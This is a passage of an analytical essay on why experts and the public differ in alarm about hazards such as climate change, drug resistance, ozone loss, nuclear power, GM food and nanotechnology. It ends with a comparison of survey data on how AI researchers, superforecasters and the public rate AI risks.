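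Some evidence for the milder form comes from a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues. Participants imagined running a foundation with $10 million for medical research and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve the money. When a disease threatened 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, about eleven times as many. But this may reflect a habit of thinking in percentages more than numbed feelings, since saving 9,000 people out of 290,000 can seem like a failure.

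Numbing would leave specialists more alarmed than the public only if specialists did not become numb too. Slovic told Climate Access that people who call themselves environmentalists stay concerned as the numbers grow, because they have thought about the scale of the problem and do not rely on gut feeling, but he gave no figures. Researchers whose work involves counting deaths may be similar, but nobody seems to have run the foundation experiment on epidemiologists.

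### Why few people raise the subject themselves

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, published in 1973, some people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard the reverse. 80 out of 99 people wrongly said that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. Another group, asked to recall the names, remembered about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others.

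Drug resistance and climate change provide few memorable examples. A death from a resistant infection usually looks like a death from pneumonia or surgical complications, so families and newspapers have no distinct event to remember. People who seldom hear about a hazard seldom mention it, so their friends hear less about it too. Judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind may also raise alarm among specialists. A hospital microbiologist who sees resistant infections every week could overestimate how common they are elsewhere. Availability is therefore a convincing explanation for why specialists are more alarmed than the public, but it does not show that the specialists' view is more accurate.

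In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), Cass Sunstein used availability to explain why Americans supported strong measures against terrorism but were fairly indifferent to climate change. He also cited outrage, short-sightedness, and "probability neglect", which means reacting to how terrible an outcome would be without considering how likely it is. He predicted that Americans would accept significant climate measures only if the costs seemed low or if new information, perhaps from a memorable disaster, convinced them that they had much to gain fairly soon.

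Even people who worry about a hazard may stop after one precaution, which Weber called the single action bias. In the early 1990s she found that farmers who were concerned about global warming typically changed their farming methods, changed their pricing or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. In a later study of farmers in Argentina, those who could store grain on the farm were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to insure their crops (−0.47). Weber's explanation is that one precaution is enough to relieve the worry. The Argentine result could also reflect good management, since a farmer with a full grain store has less need of insurance.

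### Does a hazard need a villain?

Gilbert argued that the human brain responds best to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and abrupt, and that terrorism has all four features while global warming has none. Lack of immediacy is close to the profile's delayed victims, and lack of abruptness is close to the difficulty of noticing a gradual change. The profile has no equivalent for intention or moral offence.

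Gilbert's main example was that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost no one in a typical year, than about influenza, which he said kills a quarter of a million to half a million. People associate anthrax with a murderer and influenza with an accident of nature. But influenza is also familiar, and most people who catch it recover, whereas the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans within weeks of the September 11 attacks, when the country was already frightened. Gilbert was writing a humorous newspaper essay, and his comparison cannot show how much of the difference in worry was due to intention.

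Slovic told Climate Access that people tolerate what nature does to them, and rebuild on the same spot after an earthquake or a flood, but are alarmed by small amounts of artificial chemicals in their food. This would explain why radon in a house worries people less than nuclear waste does. It is a weaker explanation for the limited alarm about climate change, which has a human cause and many companies to blame.

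COVID-19 is the clearest evidence that people can become alarmed without a villain. In early 2020, most people did not think anyone had released the virus on purpose, but they were afraid of it within weeks. Having someone to blame probably helps keep people alarmed when the harm is slow, but it seems to matter much less when others around them are dying.

### The Kaspersons' hidden hazards

Kasperson and colleagues developed the idea of social amplification mainly to explain why fairly minor risks can cause strong public concern. Two of them, Roger and Jeanne Kasperson, later examined the opposite problem. They wondered why some hazards go on growing almost unnoticed in societies where the news reports a new danger every week. In 1991 they called these "hidden hazards" and described five kinds:

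- Global elusive hazards build up slowly across many regions, with long delays and diffuse effects.
- Ideological hazards escape attention because they are bound up with something a society values. Gun ownership in the United States is an example.
- Marginal hazards harm people at the edges of a society or an economy, out of sight of those with influence.
- Amplified hazards have indirect social and economic effects that ordinary risk assessments miss.
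- Value-threatening hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can adapt.

Only the global elusive hazards closely match the profile. In the other four cases, alarm is low mainly because of the society, and the hazard itself may be easy to see.

Hidden hazards do not always alarm scientists more than the public. When a pesticide makes farmworkers ill, they know before any scientist does, so a marginal hazard may not meet the criterion that concern starts with specialists. And if an ordinary risk assessment misses an accident's indirect effects, the specialists who wrote it may be as calm as the public.

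The categories can also reflect where a hazard's victims live, which the profile leaves out. Antimicrobial resistance is a global elusive hazard, but it is also partly a marginal one, because its death rates in 2019 were highest in sub-Saharan Africa, far from most of the world's newspapers and research funds. The same deaths in Paris and New York would surely have attracted more attention.

### How well do the four hazards match the profile?

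| Hazard | Concern started with specialists | Invisible | Victims diffuse and delayed | Low salience despite stated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes. Calculations and measurements of carbon dioxide came before any complaints | Mostly. People feel heat and see floods, but cannot detect the trend or its cause | Yes. Nobody can name the people whom a given power station will harm | Partly. Concern is wide but moderate, though large protests show that many people do raise it |
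| Antimicrobial resistance | Yes. In 1940 chemists reported a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin, before the drug was in general use | Yes. A patient feels the infection, but only a laboratory test reveals resistance | Yes. Nobody can trace a future death to today's prescription | Partly. Few people raise it, but no good survey shows that most people consider it serious |
| Pandemics | Partly. Specialists warned of the general danger, but a new outbreak often comes to light because people fall ill | Partly. Nobody can see a virus, but everyone can see an epidemic | Only before an outbreak. Afterwards the victims have names within days | Probably before 2020, but not during COVID-19 |
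| Ozone depletion | Yes. The warning in 1974 came from chemists | Yes. Nobody can see ozone loss or feel the extra ultraviolet light | Yes. Skin cancer can follow decades later, and nobody can say whose cancer it caused | Mostly no. Many Americans gave up aerosol sprays soon after the warning. Interest faded after the aerosol bans of the late 1970s, but returned when scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 |

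Pandemics fit the profile worst. They match it in the years between outbreaks, when the next victims are unknown and preparation is cheap but easy to postpone, but a pandemic moves quickly once it begins. COVID-19 went from an obscure outbreak to the main concern of most governments in about three months.

Ozone depletion is stronger evidence against the idea that these features hold back alarm, because it has the first three about as clearly as climate change does and the public was still very concerned. Several things probably added to that concern. The first warnings were about a product that people had in their bathrooms and could easily replace. In the 1980s, satellite pictures showed a "hole" over Antarctica, which gave an invisible process a shape and a name. Weber cited evidence that reports about "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use its scientific name, and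 she noted that even "global warming" has no particularly frightening associations. People also feared that ozone loss would cause cancer, which they already dreaded.

A comparison of climate change and antimicrobial resistance supports the same conclusion. In the doctoral thesis *The drivers of global attention in complex and creeping crises*, Zaman (2022) treated both as slow, complex and international problems, and tried to explain why only climate change had become a major public issue. Zaman used newspapers, social media, archives and a few interviews, and found hardly any demonstrations about drug resistance and far fewer Google searches for it than for climate change.

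Zaman proposed that a slow crisis needs four conditions to gain worldwide attention: solid science, organised supporters, popular interest, and polarisation, meaning that people attach their own values to the problem and take sides. Climate change had all four, while drug resistance had only the science. Environmental groups that had campaigned against nuclear power or population growth could move on to climate change, and because the science was uncertain at first, many of them could interpret the problem in their own way. No comparable movement existed to take up drug resistance. Its experts avoided polarisation because they thought it would hinder an effective response, and their language remained too technical for most people.

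This history is plausible, but two cases cannot establish that all four conditions are necessary. Climate change and drug resistance differed on three of them at once, so any one of the three might have been enough. Popular interest is also nearly the same as what Zaman wanted to explain. The comparison does show that two hazards can match the profile about equally well and receive very different amounts of attention.

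The hazards therefore share the four features only loosely. None of the four hazards clearly had every feature throughout its history, and radon, which seldom appears on the usual list, fits better than any of them. Ozone depletion had the first three features and still alarmed the public. Specialists can also be more alarmed than the public about a hazard that strikes quickly, as they were about pandemics before 2020. The features make it likely that specialists will worry first, but how long they remain more worried than everyone else depends less on these features than on whether the hazard gains an image, a movement or someone to blame, or causes a first disaster.

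## Why were nuclear power and genetically modified food feared more by the public than by experts?

Scientists have been calmer than the public about nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and pesticides, which is the usual pattern. These three hazards can serve as a control group for the profile. If it explains why some hazards alarm specialists more than the public, these three should mostly lack its features.

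### How large are the gaps?

The best matched figures come from Pew Research Center's *An elaboration of the findings in the AAAS member survey*, which compares 2,002 American adults with 3,748 American members of the AAAS, surveyed between August and October 2014. Among the scientists, 65% favoured building more nuclear power plants, compared with 45% of the public. On GM food, 88% of the scientists considered it safe, compared with 37% of the public, the widest gap on any of the 13 issues Pew compared.

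The nuclear figures are the weaker measure of alarm, because Pew asked about building plants, not about danger. Someone can think reactors are dangerous and still prefer them to coal. Some of the nuclear gap may also come from the mix of men and women among the scientists. In 2025, 74% of American men and 44% of women favoured more nuclear plants, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*. Given that 30-point difference, a group that is 70% male will show about six points more support than the general public (0.2 × 30), whatever its members know about reactors. On GM food, American men and women differed by only 16 points, so the same calculation gives about three points. The mix could therefore explain a fair part of the 20-point nuclear gap, but hardly any of the 51-point gap on GM food.

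The American public's support for more nuclear plants has since risen, from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. If scientists still answered as they did in 2014, the gap between them and the public would now be only six points, though they may have changed their minds too. But while a record 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear energy in March 2026, 53% opposed building a plant in their own area, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*.

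GM food still worries many people outside the United States. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) reports that across 20 countries and territories, a median of 48% called GM food unsafe, 13% called it safe, and 37% said they did not know enough to answer. Russians were the most worried (70% unsafe), while Australians were evenly split (31% each way). More recent surveys also vary widely. In *Public perception of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in Montenegro*, 77% of respondents thought GM organisms endangered human health. The Taiwanese respondents in *Genetically modified organisms and sustainable development goals* rated the risks slightly below the middle of a five-point scale.

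There is a similar gap over pesticides, although the newest figures compare food tests with an opinion survey. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reports in *Pesticide residues in food* that 98.8% of 9,842 samples of common foods collected in 2024 complied with European Union law, and that the risk to consumers was low. Yet pesticide residues were the most common concern in EFSA's *Food safety* (2025), a survey of the 27 EU countries. Among people who had heard of at least one of 15 food safety topics, 39% chose residues when asked to pick up to five that worried them most.

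### Do these hazards lack the four features?

Nobody can see or feel the radiation from a damaged reactor at the doses most people would receive. Any cancers would come years later, and doctors could rarely say which ones the radiation had caused. Nuclear power resembles ozone depletion in these ways, yet it alarmed the public more than it alarmed specialists.

| Feature | Nuclear power | GM food | Pesticide residues |
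|---|---|---|---|
| Concern started with specialists | Mostly. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Mass protests came later | Mostly. Molecular biologists gave the first warnings about genetic engineering in 1974, but about laboratory microbes, not food | Partly. Chemists measured residues, but residents also reported dead birds after spraying |
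| Invisible | Yes | Yes. A shopper cannot tell without a label | Yes |
| Victims diffuse and delayed | Mostly. A bad accident can also kill workers within weeks | Yes, if one counts the harms that people fear. Nobody has identified actual victims | Yes for people who eat the food. Farmworkers can fall ill at once |
| Low salience despite stated agreement | No in the 1970s and 1980s, when large crowds protested. Less clear now | Yes, at least in the United States | Mostly no in Europe. Chemicals are what people mention first when asked about food risks |

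Invisibility and delay alone therefore cannot make the public fear a hazard more than experts do. They also cannot explain the recent change in American opinion, because radiation was just as invisible in 2025 as in 2020.

GM food is the most awkward case for the profile because it has even the feature a feared technology should be least likely to have, which is that few people seem to think about it much. Most Americans called GM food unsafe when Pew asked in 2014. But *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take On Food Issues*, an article by the Illinois public broadcaster WILL, describes a later survey in which only 16% of Americans cared a great deal about the issue, while 46% cared little or not at all. Pew also found that 25% of adults always checked whether food was labelled as genetically modified, and 31% never did. In EFSA's survey, only 6% of Europeans mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology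 when they described their worries about food in their own words, though 25% chose GM ingredients from a list.

The same list included antibiotic-resistant bacteria in food, which belong to the hazards that alarmed scientists more than the public. They worried 26% of those who answered, almost exactly as many as GM ingredients did. Resistant bacteria in food are only a small part of the problem of drug resistance. But the two answers suggest that the public can be equally worried about two hazards, and that it fears GM food more than specialists do, and resistance less, because specialists are calm about GM food and alarmed about resistance.

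Genetic engineering also shows that who first warns of a hazard is a poor guide to who will worry more later. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. For a time, few people other than specialists were concerned. By 1994, when the first GM food went on sale, two decades of laboratory work had reassured most biologists, and the public became worried instead. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine described a consensus among American experts that GM food was safe, and a Japanese expert panel reached the same conclusion in 2019. For experts to be more worried than the public, they have to stay alarmed after studying the hazard, as climate scientists have.

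### What does separate the two groups?

Researchers and commentators have suggested several other differences between feared technologies and neglected hazards. The scores below are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Possible difference | Nuclear power | GM food | Climate change | Drug resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dread | Yes | Partly | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| An identifiable company or state imposes the risk | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
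| Images of sudden catastrophe | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Benefits seem to go to others | Yes, for people who live near a plant | Yes | No | No |
| Distrust | Of those who offer reassurance | Of those who offer reassurance | Of those who give warnings | Little |
| Organised opposition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Dread is the explanation with the best experimental support, at least for nuclear power. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of power sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. All participants saw the same risk figures for each source, including the number of deaths in its worst accident (Dove 2019, *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Deployment*). Only half also saw the names of the sources.

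People who saw the names chose a share of nuclear power in the electricity supply that was 6.6 percentage points lower than the share chosen by people who didn't. The researchers concluded that dread reduced the amount of nuclear generation people chose for 2050 by 40%. If both figures describe the same difference, people chose about 16.5% nuclear power without the names (6.6 ÷ 0.4) and about 10% with them.

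Both groups knew how many people the worst accident had killed, so the death toll cannot explain the difference. But "dread" may be too narrow an explanation. The word "nuclear" could also remind people of radioactive waste or weapons, which a table of accident risks leaves out. Those are reasons to want less nuclear power, even for people who feel no dread.

GM food does not bring a disaster to mind as nuclear power does, and people may object to it more because it seems unnatural. In the Taiwanese survey, 42% agreed that GM organisms violate the laws of nature, while 21% agreed that they violate moral principles. GM food has had no accident like Chernobyl, yet in Pew's figures the gap between public and expert views was more than twice as large for GM food as for nuclear power. The public can therefore fear a hazard more than experts do without picturing a sudden catastrophe. Being able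 to picture one does not guarantee such a gap either, since everyone could picture a deadly pandemic before 2020 and few people gave it priority.

People can name someone to blame for many ordinary hazards. Cousens (2026), in *Americans Are Split on How Safe our Food Is*, reports that American respondents blamed large food and pharmaceutical companies most for unsafe food. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* lists fears about corporate control of seeds among the common objections to GM crops. Having someone to blame distinguishes GM food from drug resistance quite well, but less well from climate change, since oil companies are as easy to name as seed companies.

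Organised opposition has the same weakness as an explanation. Campaign groups have fought nuclear plants, GM crops and pesticides, but they have also built one of the world's largest protest movements around climate change. A movement can draw attention to a hazard without making the public more worried than the scientists, who may be the source of the movement's evidence.

Distrust is a more useful explanation because its effect depends on what experts are saying. People who distrust experts stay worried when experts reassure them and stay calm when experts warn them. In Pew's 2014 survey, 67% of the public said scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. According to WILL, just over half of Americans in the later survey thought that about half of scientists or fewer considered GM food safe. Many people also underestimated scientific agreement on climate change.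 Only 57% told Pew that scientists generally agreed that human activity was warming the Earth. Underestimating agreement would make people more alarmed than scientists about GM food and less alarmed about climate change. But people may also assume that scientists share their own opinion, so these answers could partly be a result of the gap between public and expert opinion rather than its cause.

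The clearest difference may be how much people would have to give up if they took the danger seriously. A shopper who worries about GM food can usually buy something else. The first widely grown GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects, so most shoppers saw little to lose by avoiding them. Someone who takes climate change seriously may have to accept more expensive energy and fewer flights, and a patient who takes antibiotic resistance seriously may have to leave the doctor without the antibiotic they wanted. Ozone depletion fits this explanation too, because aerosol sprays were easy to give up.

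This explanation fits nuclear power best among people who live near a plant. They face most of the danger, while the electricity goes to a whole region. Among Americans who told Gallup they wanted more emphasis on nuclear energy, 29% did not favour a plant in their own area.

A Japanese survey gives some reason to doubt that a lack of benefits makes laypeople more worried. *A comparative analysis of attitudes toward genome-edited food* (Shineha, Takeda and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 4,000 members of the public and 398 experts about food whose DNA has been altered with precise editing tools. Asked which three factors mattered most for society's acceptance of such food, 57% of the experts but only 22% of the public chose society's need for it. The public was more likely to choose the seriousness of the potential risks (44%, compared with 28% of the experts). A lack of benefits may still add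 to laypeople's worry, but many of them do not give it as their reason.

### Nanotechnology produced both kinds of gap

Two surveys from 2007 seem to give conflicting results about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. Most people knew little about it at the time, so researchers could study opinion before any major accident or campaign had shaped it.

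In the earlier survey, from Switzerland, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts to rate the risks and benefits of 20 briefly described uses of nanotechnology on five-point scales (*Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, 2007). They included asbestos, mobile phones and GM tomatoes for comparison. The experts saw less risk than the laypeople overall and in every category of application, according to Nanowerk's *Trust will be a key factor in the public's acceptance of nanotechnology* (2007). Laypeople rated sunscreen, ammunition, food packaging and the controlled release of medicines as the riskiest uses of nanotechnology, but rated mobile phones and GM tomatoes as riskier still.

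Experts and the public both gave asbestos their highest rating. Its fibres are too small to see in the air and its cancers take decades to appear, so the two groups can broadly agree about a hazard even when it is invisible and its harm is delayed.

Trust in government agencies and dread were important predictors of which applications people considered risky, in a similar way for laypeople and experts. In the American experiments of the 1970s, by contrast, dread predicted only lay judgments. If dread affects both groups, it is a weaker explanation for the gap between them. Trust looks like a better explanation, because the Swiss experts were more confident than the public that government agencies would protect people's health. But the study included only 46 experts, recruited because they were easy to reach.

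The American survey used a larger and more carefully chosen group. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) telephoned 1,015 adults and sent questionnaires to about 1,000 scientists and engineers whose nanotechnology papers other researchers had cited at least five times. Of these scientists and engineers, 363 replied. Both groups answered identically worded questions about seven possible harms.

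| Possible harm from nanotechnology | Who was more concerned |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Public |
| Use by terrorists | Public |
| An arms race | Public |
| Loss of jobs | Public |
| Self-replicating robots | Public |
| More pollution | Scientists |
| New health problems | Scientists |

In the same questionnaire, the scientists were therefore less worried than the public about five harms from nanotechnology and more worried about two. They were also more optimistic about its benefits, including better medical treatment and a cleaner environment, so general hostility to nanotechnology cannot explain their concern. NNI's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), a summary from the US government's nanotechnology programme, reports that only about one in ten of the public and one in twenty researchers worried about the self-replicating robots.

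Scheufele and colleagues offered two reasons for the scientists' concern about pollution and health. First, researchers had been complaining that almost nobody was studying these risks systematically. Second, campaigners had approached regulators directly, without attracting much public attention. In 2006, for example, an environmental group lobbied the EPA to regulate products containing tiny silver particles, and Amazon and another retailer then removed the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of these products. Organised opposition can thus help to make scientists more concerned than the public if it reaches mainly scientists and officials.

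Scheufele explained in Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007) that the scientists who voiced concern were saying "We don't know," not reporting known problems. Compared with the public, scientists were most worried about the harms closest to laboratory science. Highly cited materials scientists have no special knowledge of terrorism or employment, so their calmness about those subjects is weak evidence that the public was wrong.

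Both surveys can be right, because the Swiss researchers asked how risky each application was as a whole, and a single rating can hide opposite disagreements about particular harms. Anyone who averaged the seven American answers might also have concluded that the public was simply more worried. The public can worry more than experts about one harm from a technology and less about another, so a comparison needs to specify the harm as well as the measure.

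Nanotechnology still does not seem to be a prominent public worry, at least in food. In EFSA's 2025 survey, it was the least common concern of the 15 topics, chosen by 6%, and only 30% of Europeans had heard of its use in food production.

### The case for the public's judgment

The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident illustrates Slovic's point that the experts' definition of risk leaves out legitimate concerns. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and a count of radiation deaths would leave out almost all of that loss. Americans who opposed nuclear power in 2025 most often gave safety as their main reason (44%), but 14% named toxic waste, which future generations will have to guard even if it never kills anyone.

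People can also agree about the size of a risk and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In the Japanese survey, 55% of the public wanted rules that would bring the risk of genome-edited food as close to zero as possible, while 80% of the experts preferred "scientifically reasonable standards". The public's answer is sensible for someone who expects no benefit from the food, because even a tiny risk would then outweigh the benefit. Most of the experts belonged to a genome-editing society or related groups, so they had more reason to see a benefit.

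Some public distrust of industry was also reasonable. When Siegrist's team asked companies that made or used nanomaterials whether they assessed the particles' risks, 65% of those that answered said they did not.

Official reassurance can also leave out a relevant danger. When EFSA reported that most food complied with pesticide limits, the campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe replied that a quarter of the fruit and vegetables people eat contain mixtures of pesticides that EFSA does not assess, according to Agriland's *EU food passes pesticide limits despite residues*. The group has an interest in raising alarm, but its objection is fair, because the share of samples within the legal limit for each chemical does not measure the combined effect of several.

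*The Psychology of risk* describes a much stronger version of this defence, held by some scholars, in which risk does not exist independently of people's minds and cultures. That goes too far for most purposes. People's values determine whether an evacuation counts as heavily as a death, but not whether a reactor will leak or how many people will develop cancer if it does.

The defence therefore works better for nuclear power than for GM food. Pew asked Americans whether they favoured more nuclear plants, and a person can reasonably say no because of waste, cost or fairness. But Pew asked whether GM food was generally safe to eat, which is mainly a question of fact. Food & Water Europe's *The So-Called Scientific Consensus* (2020), a campaign group's report, objects that claims of scientific agreement on "safety" are vague and combine dozens of questions about health and the environment.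 That is a good reason not to treat the safety of eating GM food as proof that GM crops are good for wildlife or small farmers, but it does not explain why 57% of Americans told Pew that the food itself was unsafe. Some of them may have been objecting to the companies that sell GM seeds, because the question gave them no other way to do so.

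## Are AI specialists more worried about advanced AI than the public is?

In surveys about AI in general, AI researchers worry much less than the public, as experts usually do. But when forecasting researchers asked in 2026 how likely AI was to cause a disaster, AI experts gave a higher probability than the public did. The answer also depends on which specialists a survey includes, because people who work on AI safety are far more alarmed than most other AI researchers.

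### Concern about AI in general

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) provides the best-matched comparison. In the summer and autumn of 2024, Pew asked American adults and 1,013 AI experts how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. Another 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, compared with 47% of the experts. The other 38% of each group felt both equally.

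Social background, which Rowe and Wright raised as an objection, explains little of this gap. Women were more worried than men in both groups, and most of the experts were men. But only 24% of the women experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% of the men. If half of the experts had been women, the overall share would have risen from 15% to about 17.5%, still far below the public's 51%.

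The experts' work in AI may explain more. When Pew asked whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally, 76% of the experts expected to benefit, compared with 24% of the public. Someone who earns a living from AI can reasonably expect to gain from it, whatever they think it will do to everyone else.

The experts shared some of the public's concerns. In both groups, more people feared that the US government would regulate AI too little than feared it would go too far. Similarly, 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center warns that its expert figures represent only the experts who responded.

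A larger survey also found less concern among researchers than among the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had recently published papers on AI, out of nearly 100,000 emailed in June and July 2024. Of these researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics.

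That comparison is looser than Pew's because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from the United Kingdom, but O'Donovan's team checked the British researchers separately and found no substantial differences. Fewer than 8% of the people they invited took part, so the survey may miss researchers who have little interest in AI's effects on society.

### Many of the same harms worry both groups

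Both headline questions combine a judgment about AI's harms with one about its benefits. A person who expects great harm but even greater benefit will say that the benefits outweigh the risks, and may well feel more excited than concerned. Researchers could therefore look calmer than the public simply because they expect more good from AI.

The British comparison supports this explanation. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When choosing from a list of AI's possible harms, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

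Pew also found that the gap depended on the harm.

| Possible harm from AI | AI experts "extremely" or "very" concerned | US adults "extremely" or "very" concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Less human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

The public was much more worried than AI specialists about losing jobs and human connection, but not about bias or inaccurate information. Concern about inaccurate information was four points higher among specialists, but that difference is too small to count as a reversal of the gap.

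The clearest evidence is a 2025 comparison by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists at American institutions in 2022 and compared them with a nationally representative sample of 2,700 Americans, which Bao, Krause and colleagues had already analysed in *Whose AI?*. Both groups rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects, and the researchers sorted people by the pattern of their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

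| Expectations of AI | AI scientists | US public |
|---|---|---|
| High risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| High risks and low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Low risks and high benefits | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Medium risks and benefits | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Low risks and low benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The first two rows combined show that 50.4% of the scientists and 46.5% of the public expected high risks, so the two groups barely differed on this measure. They differed much more on benefits, which 61.5% of the scientists and 25.6% of the public expected to be high.

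On a seven-point scale of likelihood, the average answers of the scientists and the public differed by no more than 0.3 points on any of five risks, including job losses, worse inequality and threats to personal liberty. The scientists rated each of five benefits as more likely than the public did, by an average of 0.4 to 1.5 points.

The public answered in 2020 and the scientists in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, and none of the ten effects was a mass catastrophe. Still, the answers show that researchers in a survey can be much more positive about AI than the public without being any less aware of its dangers.

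### Could AI escape human control?

One study did ask both groups about the most extreme outcomes. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. For likelihood, −100 meant "will not happen" and +100 "will happen".

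| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |

The public thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity or escape control than the experts did. This is the best direct evidence that the usual pattern, in which the public worries more than experts, holds for AI catastrophe.

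Only about 25 experts rated each statement (119 × 15/71). Individual answers in the study typically varied by about 65 points, so an average of 25 answers has a standard error of about 13 points (65/√25). The 11-point differences over jobs and social division could therefore easily be due to chance, unlike the 56-point difference over the destruction of humanity.

But the scale is too coarse for judging unlikely disasters. Its lowest three points correspond to −100, −60 and −20, so the average expert rating was between the lowest two, and the average public rating was at the third. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 2% would probably tick the same lowest box as one who puts it at one in a billion, although the first has good reason to be alarmed. The ten-year limit also leaves out the fears of researchers who worry mainly about what AI will do later in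 the century.

The ratings of personal risk are harder to interpret. Both groups rated an AI that supervised their private lives as a greater risk to them (65 for the experts and 67 for the public) than one that destroyed humanity. Nobody would be safe if an AI destroyed humanity, so people must have considered how likely each outcome was. These ratings therefore do not measure how bad people thought an outcome would be.

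### How likely is an AI disaster?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, avoids the coarse scale by asking for probabilities. Its regular panel includes AI scientists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers and economists, whom it groups as experts. It also includes members of the American public and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy in forecasting earlier world events.

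Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), including how likely AI was to cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. A few weeks earlier, for the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists had said whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

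| Group | Median probability of the harmful event by 2050 | Share expecting AI to be good for the US |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 62% | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 69.8% |
| Public | 35% | 42.0% |

The experts thought the event was nearly twice as likely as the public did, so the gap is reversed on this measure. But the experts were also more optimistic about AI as a whole. The superforecasters were the most optimistic group, and they also gave disaster the highest probability.

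These answers are consistent, because the event could be small compared with everything else AI might do in 25 years. The forecasters most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Someone can expect AI to cause a power failure that kills 50 people and still think it will do more good than harm, just as most people think cars are worth having despite fatal crashes.

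The public may give a lower probability because it expects AI to improve more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. More capable and more widely used AI has more opportunities to do good and harm, which would explain why the experts and superforecasters expected more of each.

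The public's date already looks too late. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. The public had expected AI to reach only about three hours by the end of the year. If the public gave a lower probability of disaster because it expected slow progress, its estimate deserves less weight than the experts'.

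Knowledge of AI cannot be the only reason for the gap, because the superforecasters are not AI specialists and gave the highest probability. Practice at forecasting may matter as much. An experienced forecaster would notice that the question allows 25 years and sets a fairly low threshold, while someone less used to such questions may just consider whether a disaster sounds likely. The panel's public members are also unusual because most of them were especially engaged participants in earlier research, although the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

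The experts in the same survey also estimated the probability of a much larger disaster, an AI catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
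|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

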